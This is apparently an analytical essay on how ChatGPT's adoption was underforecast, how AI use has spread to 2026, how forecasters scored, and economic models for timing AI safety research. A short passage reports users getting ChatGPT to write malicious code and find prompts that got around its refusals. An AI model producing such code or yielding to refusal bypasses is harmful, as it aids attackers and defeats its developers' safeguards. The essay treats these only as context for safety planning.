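Word of mouth must have mattered a great deal, because ChatGPT had no advance publicity. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of its answers. According to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Enjoyed 28% Organic Search Traffic and 11.7 Million Social Visits*, only 3.4% of desktop traffic in early 2023 came from links on social media, while 65.6% came directly and 28% from search engines. The low social media share isn't evidence against word of mouth, because direct traffic includes people who saw a screenshot and typed in the address, as well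 as returning users.

A forecaster inside OpenAI could have known about the old model, the chat window, the price and the easy set-up, because the company chose them, but nobody could have known how readily users would recruit others. The Bass model calls this q, the strength of imitation. A private test with 50 people provides almost no evidence about q, because testers can't pass on a product their friends can't use. The test was weak evidence even about daily use, since five daily users out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 21%. OpenAI could have learned more by first opening ChatGPT to the public in one small country and counting how many new users each existing user brought in.

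Three months after the launch, Leike said he would love to know what had made ChatGPT go viral, adding, "we don't understand. We don't know." The explanations above all fit the facts, but a single launch that combined them isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

### What a better forecast would have changed

The low forecast affected OpenAI's safety preparations. Agarwal told Heaven that the team didn't see ChatGPT as a completely new risk, and that the risk "felt fine" for a research preview. OpenAI applied the standard it had used for earlier models and added some testing in which staff and outside groups tried to make the chatbot misbehave. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise ChatGPT had launched, according to the *Atlantic*.

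Then millions of people started using ChatGPT, and some of them got it to write malicious code or found prompts that got around its refusals. OpenAI already knew about most of these weaknesses. Agarwal said the chatbot's popularity made known problems "bubble up and become critical". Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would care about its political leanings, and that better-chosen training data could have reduced the problem.

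An accurate forecast would therefore have been a good reason to do some safety work earlier, perhaps by delaying the launch a few weeks. That work could produce results quickly because it addressed known faults in a nearly finished product. Nothing in these interviews suggests that a better user forecast would have led OpenAI to put more people on research that takes years. Leike also doubted that anyone could prepare fully, because the real safety problems are very hard to anticipate before people use a system. That favours keeping staff free to respond after a launch over trying to fix everything beforehand.

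### How Google and Microsoft responded

OpenAI's rivals treated the surprise mainly as evidence about what they could sell. In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May.

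The mention of Trust and Safety doesn't prove that Google cut safety research. Such departments mostly deal with abuse of a company's services, some of the staff who moved may have worked on making the new products safer, and Grant and Metz don't say how many people moved. There is clearer evidence that Google became more willing to take risks. It had held back its own chatbot, LaMDA, partly for fear that misuse would damage its reputation. After ChatGPT, it planned to "recalibrate" its appetite for risk and to release 20 AI products within the year, according to *New York Times* reporting that Kahn summarises.

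Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft announced a version of Bing with a built-in chatbot the next day, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 59*. Pichai has since said that Google would probably have launched a few months later if OpenAI had not gone first. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that Google's chatbot still had many problems in 2022. ChatGPT's popularity gave Google less time to fix them.

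Microsoft had a clear incentive, since Bing had about 3% of the search market against Google's 90% or more, and search had earned Google $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI of up to $10 billion. ChatGPT doesn't fully explain that investment, because Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and OpenAI was already raising money when it launched the chatbot. But Microsoft was now paying for more computing power and more products at a company whose product had just proved popular.

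When adoption is fast, a company keeps a much larger share of the gains from capabilities research than from safety research. This helps explain why Google and Microsoft responded to ChatGPT with products, while Bengio, who had no search business to protect, moved to safety. OpenAI came under the same pressure, and when Leike left in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

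### How much weight one launch can bear

ChatGPT's launch shows that people with excellent access to a product can underestimate its first-week adoption by a factor of ten, and that an AI capability can attract little public attention for a year and then spread in days. One launch can't show how often either happens, and Meta's failures in the same year suggest that forecasts can also be too high. Meta presumably expected Galactica to last longer than three days. Multiplying every adoption forecast by ten because of ChatGPT would have produced a badly wrong forecast for Galactica.

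If OpenAI had seen even a 5% chance of the demo reaching a million users, it would have been worth taking a few days to decide who would handle misuse if the demo became popular, and what other work those people would drop.

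## AI adoption since 2023, forecast and measured

OpenAI said in a September 2026 recap of its developer conference that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In August 2026, American workers were spending about 5% of their working hours with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. In spring 2026, fewer than 20% of American businesses reported using AI. These figures measure different aspects of adoption, so a forecaster could get one right and another badly wrong.

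### Users, messages and working hours

OpenAI's figure comes from its own records, so it is better supported than the outside estimates of ChatGPT's early audience. If each user is a different person, users make up about one-seventh of the world's population. But someone who asks for a recipe on Sunday counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. The figure is therefore good evidence of how many people a faulty product could reach, but not of how much they depend on it.

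Usage logs contain more detail about what people do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. A questionnaire would measure this poorly, because few people could remember accurately how often they correct a chatbot. But everyone in the study had signed up to use ChatGPT, so the study can't show how many scientists use AI.

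Logs are also an unreliable guide to whose work AI is helping with. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared their own survey of American workers with logs from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The shares of use going to each work task had a correlation below 0.4 between any two of the four datasets. The main problem seems to be that the software classifying the conversations has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so a lawyer drafting a contract and an analyst writing a report both look like people editing documents. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes that task. The ten most common tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in the logs but 22% in the survey.

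The survey covers Americans aged 18 to 64 and has included questions on generative AI since August 2024. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the results, 60.8% of them used generative AI in August 2026, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it for work. Workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using it and, by their own estimates, saved 2.1%, or about 24 minutes for each hour of use. Those estimates may be unreliable, because programmers in the METR trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

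Use at work seems to have stalled in 2026. TechInformed reports that in January and February 43% of workers used AI on the job, for 5.2% of all working hours. By August the share of workers was slightly lower and the share of hours almost the same. Each round of the survey has had about 4,500 respondents, so a dip of two or three points could be sampling error, but there is no sign of growth. Overall use did grow, by about 6 points from the 54.6% that *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported the previous November. It had grown by 10 points in the 12 months before that.

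The measure of hours counts only the time a person spends using AI, which becomes a greater weakness as AI improves. A programmer who gives an AI agent a day's work might report ten minutes of use. AI could therefore be doing a growing amount of work while the share of hours stays flat.

In August 2025, the economists also began asking about individual tasks. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which of those AI helped with. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". According to a St. Louis Fed column on the results, at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations. At least half of workers use it in 40% of occupations, but fewer than 3% of tasks reach that share. So when some workers use AI for a task, many others usually still do it without AI.

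### What companies report

Survey estimates of how many companies use AI differ widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau figure of 19.8% for late April 2026.

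Firm size explains part of the gap. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size, and most businesses are small. Among those with at least 250 employees, 35.3% used AI in late March, which is still only about half of 69%. The bureau asks only about the previous two weeks, and the person answering may not know that colleagues use chatbots. The executives' answers about how much they use AI are much closer to the household survey's results. They used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or roughly 4% of a 40-hour week.

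Through October 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods and services, and in October, 10% said yes. In November it began asking about use in "any of its business functions", so October's 10% and April's 19.8% are not directly comparable. Under the old wording, adoption had risen by only 4 points in the previous year. The change also means nobody can check a useful forecast from October, when 14% of businesses expected to be using AI in production within six months.

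Yu and colleagues tried to measure deeper adoption from the annual reports that large American companies file with the financial regulator. The law prohibits materially false statements in these filings, which makes them more trustworthy than press releases. The researchers extracted the paragraphs about AI and used a language model to score each company from 1, for no current adoption, to 5, for AI embedded throughout the business and central to its strategy and finances. In 2025, 11% of S&P 500 companies scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, which required AI in production and explicit expectations of savings or revenue. In 2022, only 5% had scored 4 or 5.

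Two-thirds of the companies with the top score were technology companies. Fewer than 20 of the roughly 430 other companies received it. Many technology companies also sell AI, so their scores may partly reflect their products rather than their own use of AI. But companies don't have to tell investors about every internal use, so the method probably misses some adoption.

Few employers have seen much effect from AI yet. Nine in ten of the executives reported no change in employment or productivity at their firms over three years. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee among the S&P 500 companies. But *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which compares Europe and the United States, found that productivity had grown faster in recent years in industries that used more AI. The economists don't claim that AI caused the faster growth,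 and they found no clear link between AI use and employment. The executives' reports and the industry data could both be right, since an executive could easily fail to notice a productivity gain of 1% or 2% spread over three years.

Workers' answers about their own jobs also suggest modest change. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed Americans about the years 2023 to 2026. About 3% had lost a job to AI, 6% had moved into a role that AI created and 9% had received a promotion linked to AI. The poll left out people who had lost a job and not found another, so 3% is probably too low.

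### How forecasts about AI have scored

Forecasts have been least accurate about AI capabilities, somewhat more accurate about AI companies' revenue, and most accurate about how much workers use AI. The main evidence is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Todd belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute collects precise forecasts from experts, as well as forecasts from the public and from superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a separate survey with a shorter horizon.

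| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Score on Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Todd |
| Longest software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April | Todd |
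| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Todd |
| Share of US work AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |

The 32% for FrontierMath was Todd's own forecast, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He had expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, but it reached roughly that level more than three years early. Academic researchers were even further off. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

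Todd's title is a little too sweeping, because the forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis did well over a single year. They got FrontierMath almost exactly right and missed badly only on Cybench. In August 2025, Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than these forecasters expected for the end of 2025. Who a survey recruits can apparently affect its accuracy as much as how far ahead they forecast.

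Todd blames two mistakes for his errors. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but AI stayed on the faster one. He also misread the benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may soon have a large one. Both mistakes concern the pace of technical progress, so correcting them wouldn't show how quickly a hospital or an insurance company will change its procedures.

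The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, overestimated the overall pace of AI progress but underestimated revenue. It described AI advancing to superintelligence within about three years. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. According to Todd, the scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd may have made the opposite errors. He predicted much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but he also predicted combined revenue of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which he concedes may prove too high.

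The panel's experts forecast adoption more accurately than capability, which grew far faster than they expected. Their 4% forecast in the table was too low, even though they gave it during 2025, less than a year ahead. But they expected the share of working hours to reach 8% in 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that quotes their results. Constant growth from 4% in 2025 to 8% in 2027 would put the share between 5% and 6% in August 2026, and the measured figure was 5.3%. That is lower than the 5.7% in Todd's comparison, so either use fell slightly or the estimates are noisy. Either way, the growth in adoption that the experts forecast looks about right.

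The experts' longer forecast is harder to judge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The share is 5.3% after a year in which it barely changed, and it would have to grow by about a third every year until the end of 2030 to reach 18%.

When capability runs years ahead of forecast, planners should not bring adoption forecasts forward by the same amount. Doing so after the FrontierMath results would have moved the 18% forecast from 2030 to 2027, which would require use at work to more than triple in about a year. The right adjustment depends on the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND Corporation's April 2026 review, recommends basing safety and security measures on capability, while labour and education policy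 can follow changes in the economy. Low adoption by businesses is therefore not a good reason for a laboratory to put off work on misuse.

It is less clear whose forecasts a planner should use. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions, not all about AI, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 round of the panel in which superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Todd judges that company leaders did better than any of these groups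 and were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That rule fits the recent past, but Todd derived it after seeing the results, and the leaders' forecasts were mostly about capability.

Forecasts by people who follow AI for a living are still wrong about as often as they are right. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% success rate is better than the roughly 35% to 40% typical of older technology forecasts, but the report chose its own questions, graded its own answers and predicted only a year ahead.

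### Why deep adoption might stay slow

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations, regulation and liability set the pace. People can hold this view without being sceptical about the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a group of "economic skeptics" who may expect human-level AI soon but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later. Human-level AI could arrive by 2030, for example, and still have no major effect on jobs until 2045.

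The usual historical evidence for slow adoption is electricity. American factories began to install electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, because owners first had to redesign the factories around it. The comparison is suggestive, but companies can get new software over the internet in minutes and try it without rebuilding anything.

The better evidence comes from differences between people who have access to the same AI. Bick and colleagues found that on most tasks fewer than half of workers use AI. If weak technology were the main obstacle, workers doing the same task would mostly make the same choice. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their tasks would predict, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or modest technical skills, while workers with a lot of autonomy use it more. Use is also rare in jobs involving care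 or safety, where somebody has to take responsibility for mistakes. National differences fit this pattern. *Mind the Gap* found large gaps between Europe and the United States, and linked adoption to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. None of this proves that management causes adoption, since well-managed firms may also have more work that suits AI.

Yu and colleagues describe how a sensible company could be slow to adopt even a very good system. It has to reassign tasks and retrain people, and may lose money at first. Economists call this a J-curve because performance dips before it rises. A company that supplies others must also consider how the AI's mistakes would affect its customers. Yu and colleagues cite a study of workers by Makridis in which the best predictor of frequent use was whether employees thought their organisation had a clear plan for AI, which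 better models have not supplied so far.

AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between capability and deployment. In a 2023 survey that the RAND review cites, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. This evidence is weak because rewording the question can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, and a forecast about mathematics by researchers in the same field was 28 years too late.

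### Why capable systems might speed up their own adoption

The opposing argument, associated with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, concerns systems that don't exist yet. Companies have to reorganise around an ordinary tool, but a sufficiently capable AI worker could read a company's documents, learn its procedures on the job and fit into the organisation as it is, much as a new employee does. Companies that refused to use such workers would lose business to those that did. The researcher Tom Davidson has built a model in which even partial automation of intellectual work speeds up later adoption.

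Early adoption has been fast. According to Harvard University, generative AI reached about 44% of American workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Those who expect slow diffusion reply that opening a chatbot is much easier than buying a computer was in 1985, and that the two technologies should be compared on deep integration instead.

Revenue is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, while the share of American workers using AI was flat. Some of that money came from consumers and customers abroad, but some businesses were probably also using far more AI than before. This would make sense if agents were taking on large amounts of work at a minority of firms, mostly in software. Household surveys would be slow to detect that, since they measure how many people use AI and for how long. But revenue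 doesn't show whether the work was worth the price, since companies can spend heavily on something that turns out not to help.

The lack of large economic effects favours neither side. Slow adoption would explain it, but so would the early part of a J-curve, and both are compatible with AI eventually transforming the economy. A study of Danish workers, cited in the RAND review, found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. Someone who expected rapid change only once much better systems arrived would have predicted the same result.

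The two sides may be talking about different obstacles. An AI system could plausibly write the code that connects it to a company's old databases, work out which staff need training and prepare the documents a regulator wants. But it can't grant itself a medical licence, take legal responsibility for a patient's death or make a union accept redundancies. If so, fast adoption is most plausible in software, finance and consulting, and least plausible in hospitals and public services. A single forecast of "AI adoption" would then average over industries that adopt AI at very different speeds.

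Some of the dispute is also about capability. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Anthropic's staff and American adults that examined why the two groups expect different economic effects from AI. More than half of staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of the work they do now, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar. If members of the public came to share the staff's view of capability, they might therefore also share their view of jobs. Among people already using AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Anthropic's employees are not typical workers, and they have a financial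 interest in believing that AI is this useful, but their answers may also show what AI use looks like once organisational obstacles are gone.

### A test that would separate the two views

To settle the dispute before far more capable systems arrive, the RAND review suggests working out how capable a system must be to overcome the obstacles to its adoption. This deserves more attention than it gets, because until advocates of fast diffusion name a level of capability, they can answer every disappointing adoption figure by saying that the systems aren't good enough yet. Advocates of slow diffusion can similarly dismiss any rapid adoption as shallow.

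Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94%, while the share of working hours that Americans spent using AI hardly changed. This counts against the idea that each improvement in capability quickly produces a matching increase in use. It doesn't refute the stronger claim about systems that can take over whole jobs, and eight months is a short time for companies to change.

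A fairer test would follow tasks where rules and management stay the same while the models improve. Clerical work is a good candidate, since AI seems able to do much of it and many clerical workers still don't use it. If more capable systems overcome the obstacles to their own adoption, use should climb steeply in these jobs without any change in privacy law or company policy, and the share of tasks on which at least half of workers use AI should rise well above 3%. If organisations are the limit, use should rise mainly where employers change their rules or reorganise the work, whichever model they have. Economists would also need to count work that agents finish without supervision, perhaps by asking companies what share of their invoices, claims or code no employee worked on. Otherwise the surveys could miss years of growth in the most important form of adoption.

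## When safety work is worth most

Even with a perfect forecast of capability and adoption, a laboratory would still have to work out how an earlier deadline changes the value of safety research. Since 2014, a few researchers have tried to weigh the greater urgency against the shorter time to prepare. They mostly write about *AI timelines*, meaning a probability distribution over when AI will have transformative effects, but much of their reasoning also applies to deployment speed.

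### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord made an influential case for delaying some kinds of work on existential risks, which are dangers of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. His main reason is that people see distant problems poorly, which he calls nearsightedness, so much early work on them is wasted. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Bengio gave a similar reason for staying out of safety research before 2023.

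Ord sets several considerations against nearsightedness. Correcting a field's course early saves more wasted effort than correcting it late. Training is also worth more early, since people have longer to use what they learn. Work that recruits other people can multiply, and he thinks an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning each step has to wait for the one before, like the floors of a skyscraper, so hiring more people in the last year can't make up for missing steps. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

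He concluded that people should start with recruitment, training and choosing a direction, and leave most research on specific risks for later decades. He thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early.

That advice depended on having 25 to 35 years. Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his own median for transformative AI was 2038. That is only two years earlier than the survey's overall median, but the time left has fallen from 26 years to 12. Nearsightedness should therefore be a much weaker reason to wait than it was, at least for people who expect transformative AI to resemble today's systems. It is still a serious concern for people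 who expect a long wait. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that only 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, did not arrive until 2050.

Another reason to wait is that AI may soon do much of the research itself, but this helps safety only if it happens in time. *Will we get automated alignment research* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new ideas. The forecast is based on about a week's thought. If it is right, though, the deadline will start approaching faster before safety researchers get the tools they were waiting for. The economist Li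 Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that postponing a pause for safety research is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have faded.

### Why the last unit of work is worth less

Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case for doing specific research now. If AI arrives late, many people will have had a chance to work on its dangers. If it arrives early, only the people working now will have had that chance, so each of them will account for a larger share of the total effort.

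How much this matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Nobody knows how much work it will take to make advanced AI safe, even to within a factor of ten. In an earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggested a simple way to represent this ignorance. Suppose a problem takes at least x units of work and at most y, and that every doubling in between is equally likely to be the one that solves it. If people do r units in total before they need the solution, their chance of having solved it is

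P = ln(r/x) / ln(y/x).

Differentiating with respect to r gives the extra chance of success from one more unit:

dP/dr = 1 / (r ln(y/x)).

The logarithm in this expression doesn't depend on r, so the marginal value of work is proportional to 1/r. Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold increase in total work adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 points if the total would otherwise be 100, and about 0.011 points if it would be 1,000.

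An extra year of safety research makes a difference only if it raises the total amount of research, including future work, past what the problem requires. That is less likely when the total is large, even if the extra year comes before the rest.

A similar pattern should hold for a whole research field. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field's problems are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude of difficulty, and that the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Each tenfold band of difficulty then offers about the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the band below. Doubling the total work should therefore roughly halve the value of another unit of work. In one of his examples, where researchers tackle 100 problems in parallel, doubling the total from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts that value by a factor of only about 1.4.

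The formula also fails when the total is very small. As r approaches zero, 1/r grows without limit, so work toward hopelessly short deadlines would be the most valuable. But a problem that needs a minimum amount of work stays unsolved until people have done that much. If AI arrived next month, one more safety researcher starting from scratch would probably achieve nothing. The formula doesn't suit predictable work either, such as checking a known list of faults, where the hundredth hour may achieve about as much as the first.

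### Comparing early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt used the 1/r rule to compare safety work for two scenarios. In the early one, human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the late one, it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. His direct-value model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work other people do later. The value of a unit of work for the early scenario, divided by the value of a unit for the late one, is then

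(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early),

where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how well today's researchers can aim their work at it, and r is the total work people will do before they need a solution.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, made the estimates. Their median answers were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for aim and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but by their estimates, work to prepare for it was about three times as valuable.

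His growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work leads to more work. Anyone who adds 1% to the work done so far also adds 1% to the total at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whether the total is large or small, so the deadline doesn't affect the comparison. Only the ratio of probabilities and the amount of past work on each problem matter. The median estimate was that the late scenario had received three times as much past work, which makes one more unit a smaller percentage increase there. Multiplying the probability ratio by this factor gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for the late scenario is worth about one and a half times as much as work for the early one.

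Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The inputs are weak evidence, since only five people estimated each quantity other than the probabilities. Their answers for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. The direct-value model gives 0.12 with the lowest answers and 153 with the highest.

The probabilities have changed a great deal since 2015. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) shows that the average forecast of the time until AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasts made by several independent methods have moved earlier and that the gap between optimists and pessimists has narrowed. Ord, who is fairly cautious by current standards, gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years and an even chance by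 2038. That probably implies a chance of around 40% by 2035 and a similar chance over the following 50 years, so the ratio between the two is about 1.

| Model | Value of early relative to late work, probability ratio 0.22 | Same, probability ratio 1 | Probability ratio at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct value | 3.3 | 15 | 0.07 |
| Growth | 0.66 | 3 | 0.33 |

Preparing for early AI is now the better choice in both models. The other inputs are eleven years old, so the figure of 15 is too unreliable to plan around, but the direction of the result is hard to reverse. If early and late AI are equally likely, preparing for late AI could be worth more in the direct-value model only if people did less work before a late deadline than before an early one, or if they could target their work far better at distant AI than at near AI. Neither is plausible. The growth model's result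 is easier to overturn, because that takes only a different view of where past work has gone.

### How deployment speed enters the calculation

Deployment speed can change r, the amount of work people finish before they need protection. Suppose safety researchers do 1,000 researcher-years of work a year on some new form of misuse, and the AI capability that makes it possible arrives in three years. If the capability reaches widespread use a year later, r is 4,000. If widespread use takes five years instead, r is 8,000. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth twice as much when deployment is fast. But if the danger starts inside the developer's laboratory, as with AI that designs its successors, r is 3,000 regardless of deployment speed.

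Fast deployment raises the value of extra safety research less when more work has already been done. If researchers had already done 10,000 researcher-years of relevant work, the totals would be 14,000 under fast deployment and 18,000 under slow deployment, and an extra researcher-year would be worth only 29% more under fast deployment. A forecast of fast deployment is therefore a better reason to start on a neglected problem than to add people to a crowded one.

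The delay between capability and use could be very long. Ord suggested to Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might start out like an extraordinarily bright graduate, since some experience, such as living through a business cycle, takes calendar time. He estimated that it could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Yet he sets his "deadline for alignment" at the point when AI could take over the world, rather than when it could run Apple. A long delay in adoption therefore gives safety researchers little or no extra time to prevent a takeover.

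Uncertainty about the deadline also changes the value of work. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose researchers do one unit of work a year, starting from nothing. If they know the deadline is ten years away, an extra unit is worth 1/10, or 0.1. If the deadline is equally likely to be four or 16 years away, the average wait is still ten years, but the extra unit is worth

½ × 1/4 + ½ × 1/16 = 0.156.

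That is 56% more, because the early deadline adds more value than the late one takes away. This is why Cotton-Barratt says to average 1/r rather than r. With a narrower spread of seven or 13 years, the value is only 0.11. Technology forecasts with specific dates have often missed by more than 30% of their horizon, so the wide spread isn't excessive.

But this holds only for work that can be ready in time. A project that takes five years to produce anything useful is worth nothing if the deadline comes in four, so its expected value is ½ × 1/16, or 0.031, compared with 0.1 when researchers know they have ten years. Uncertainty therefore cuts the slow project's value by more than two-thirds, even though it raises the value of quick work by half. A manager who becomes less sure about deployment speed has a reason to change which safety projects to fund, even if the total budget stays the same.

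### How fast a funder should spend

Cook and Corlouer replaced the choice between early and late scenarios with a full spending schedule. They imagine one funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend and how much to invest. In a stripped-down version of their model, the funder's money M grows at a rate g, and spending x a year on research builds up a stock of research R:

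dM/dt = gM − x

dR/dt = x^0.3.

The exponent of 0.3 represents diminishing returns, since doubling the spending rate produces only 23% more research a year. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))),

where R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance and l sets how sharply the odds improve around that point. The funder chooses the schedule that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over all the dates on which AGI might arrive.

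The full model adds a second stock, influence over the companies and governments that develop AI. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, while research loses only about 3% a year. Influence also becomes more expensive as other people compete for it. A formula combines research and influence into a measure of preparedness, which determines the chance of success.

The most important difference from the 1/r rule is that the curve for Q is S-shaped. Under the 1/r rule, once a solution is possible at all, the earliest units of research are the most valuable. On an S-curve, extra research helps little when the chance of success is low, a lot when it is moderate, and little again when it is high. At a 4% chance of success, another unit of research raises that chance by less than a sixth as much as it would at 50%.

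Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median dates of AGI and three levels of difficulty. They called the problem easy if AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well, medium if the chance was 10% and hard if it was 4%. These are the average shares of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030:

| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
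| 2030 | about 25% | about 30% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | about 5% |

They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year. The nearer AGI is, the faster funders should spend at every level of difficulty, which fits the 1/r argument. But the effect of difficulty depends on the date. If AGI is probably decades away, a funder facing a hard problem does better to invest the money and reach the steep part of the curve later. If AGI is probably eight years away, the money has too little time to grow, so a harder problem calls for faster spending.

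Choosing the best schedule also matters much more when AGI is near. If the problem is moderately hard and the median forecast for AGI is 2030, the best schedule raises the chance of success by 39% in relative terms, compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely. If the problem is hard and the median is 2050, the improvement is only 1.6%.

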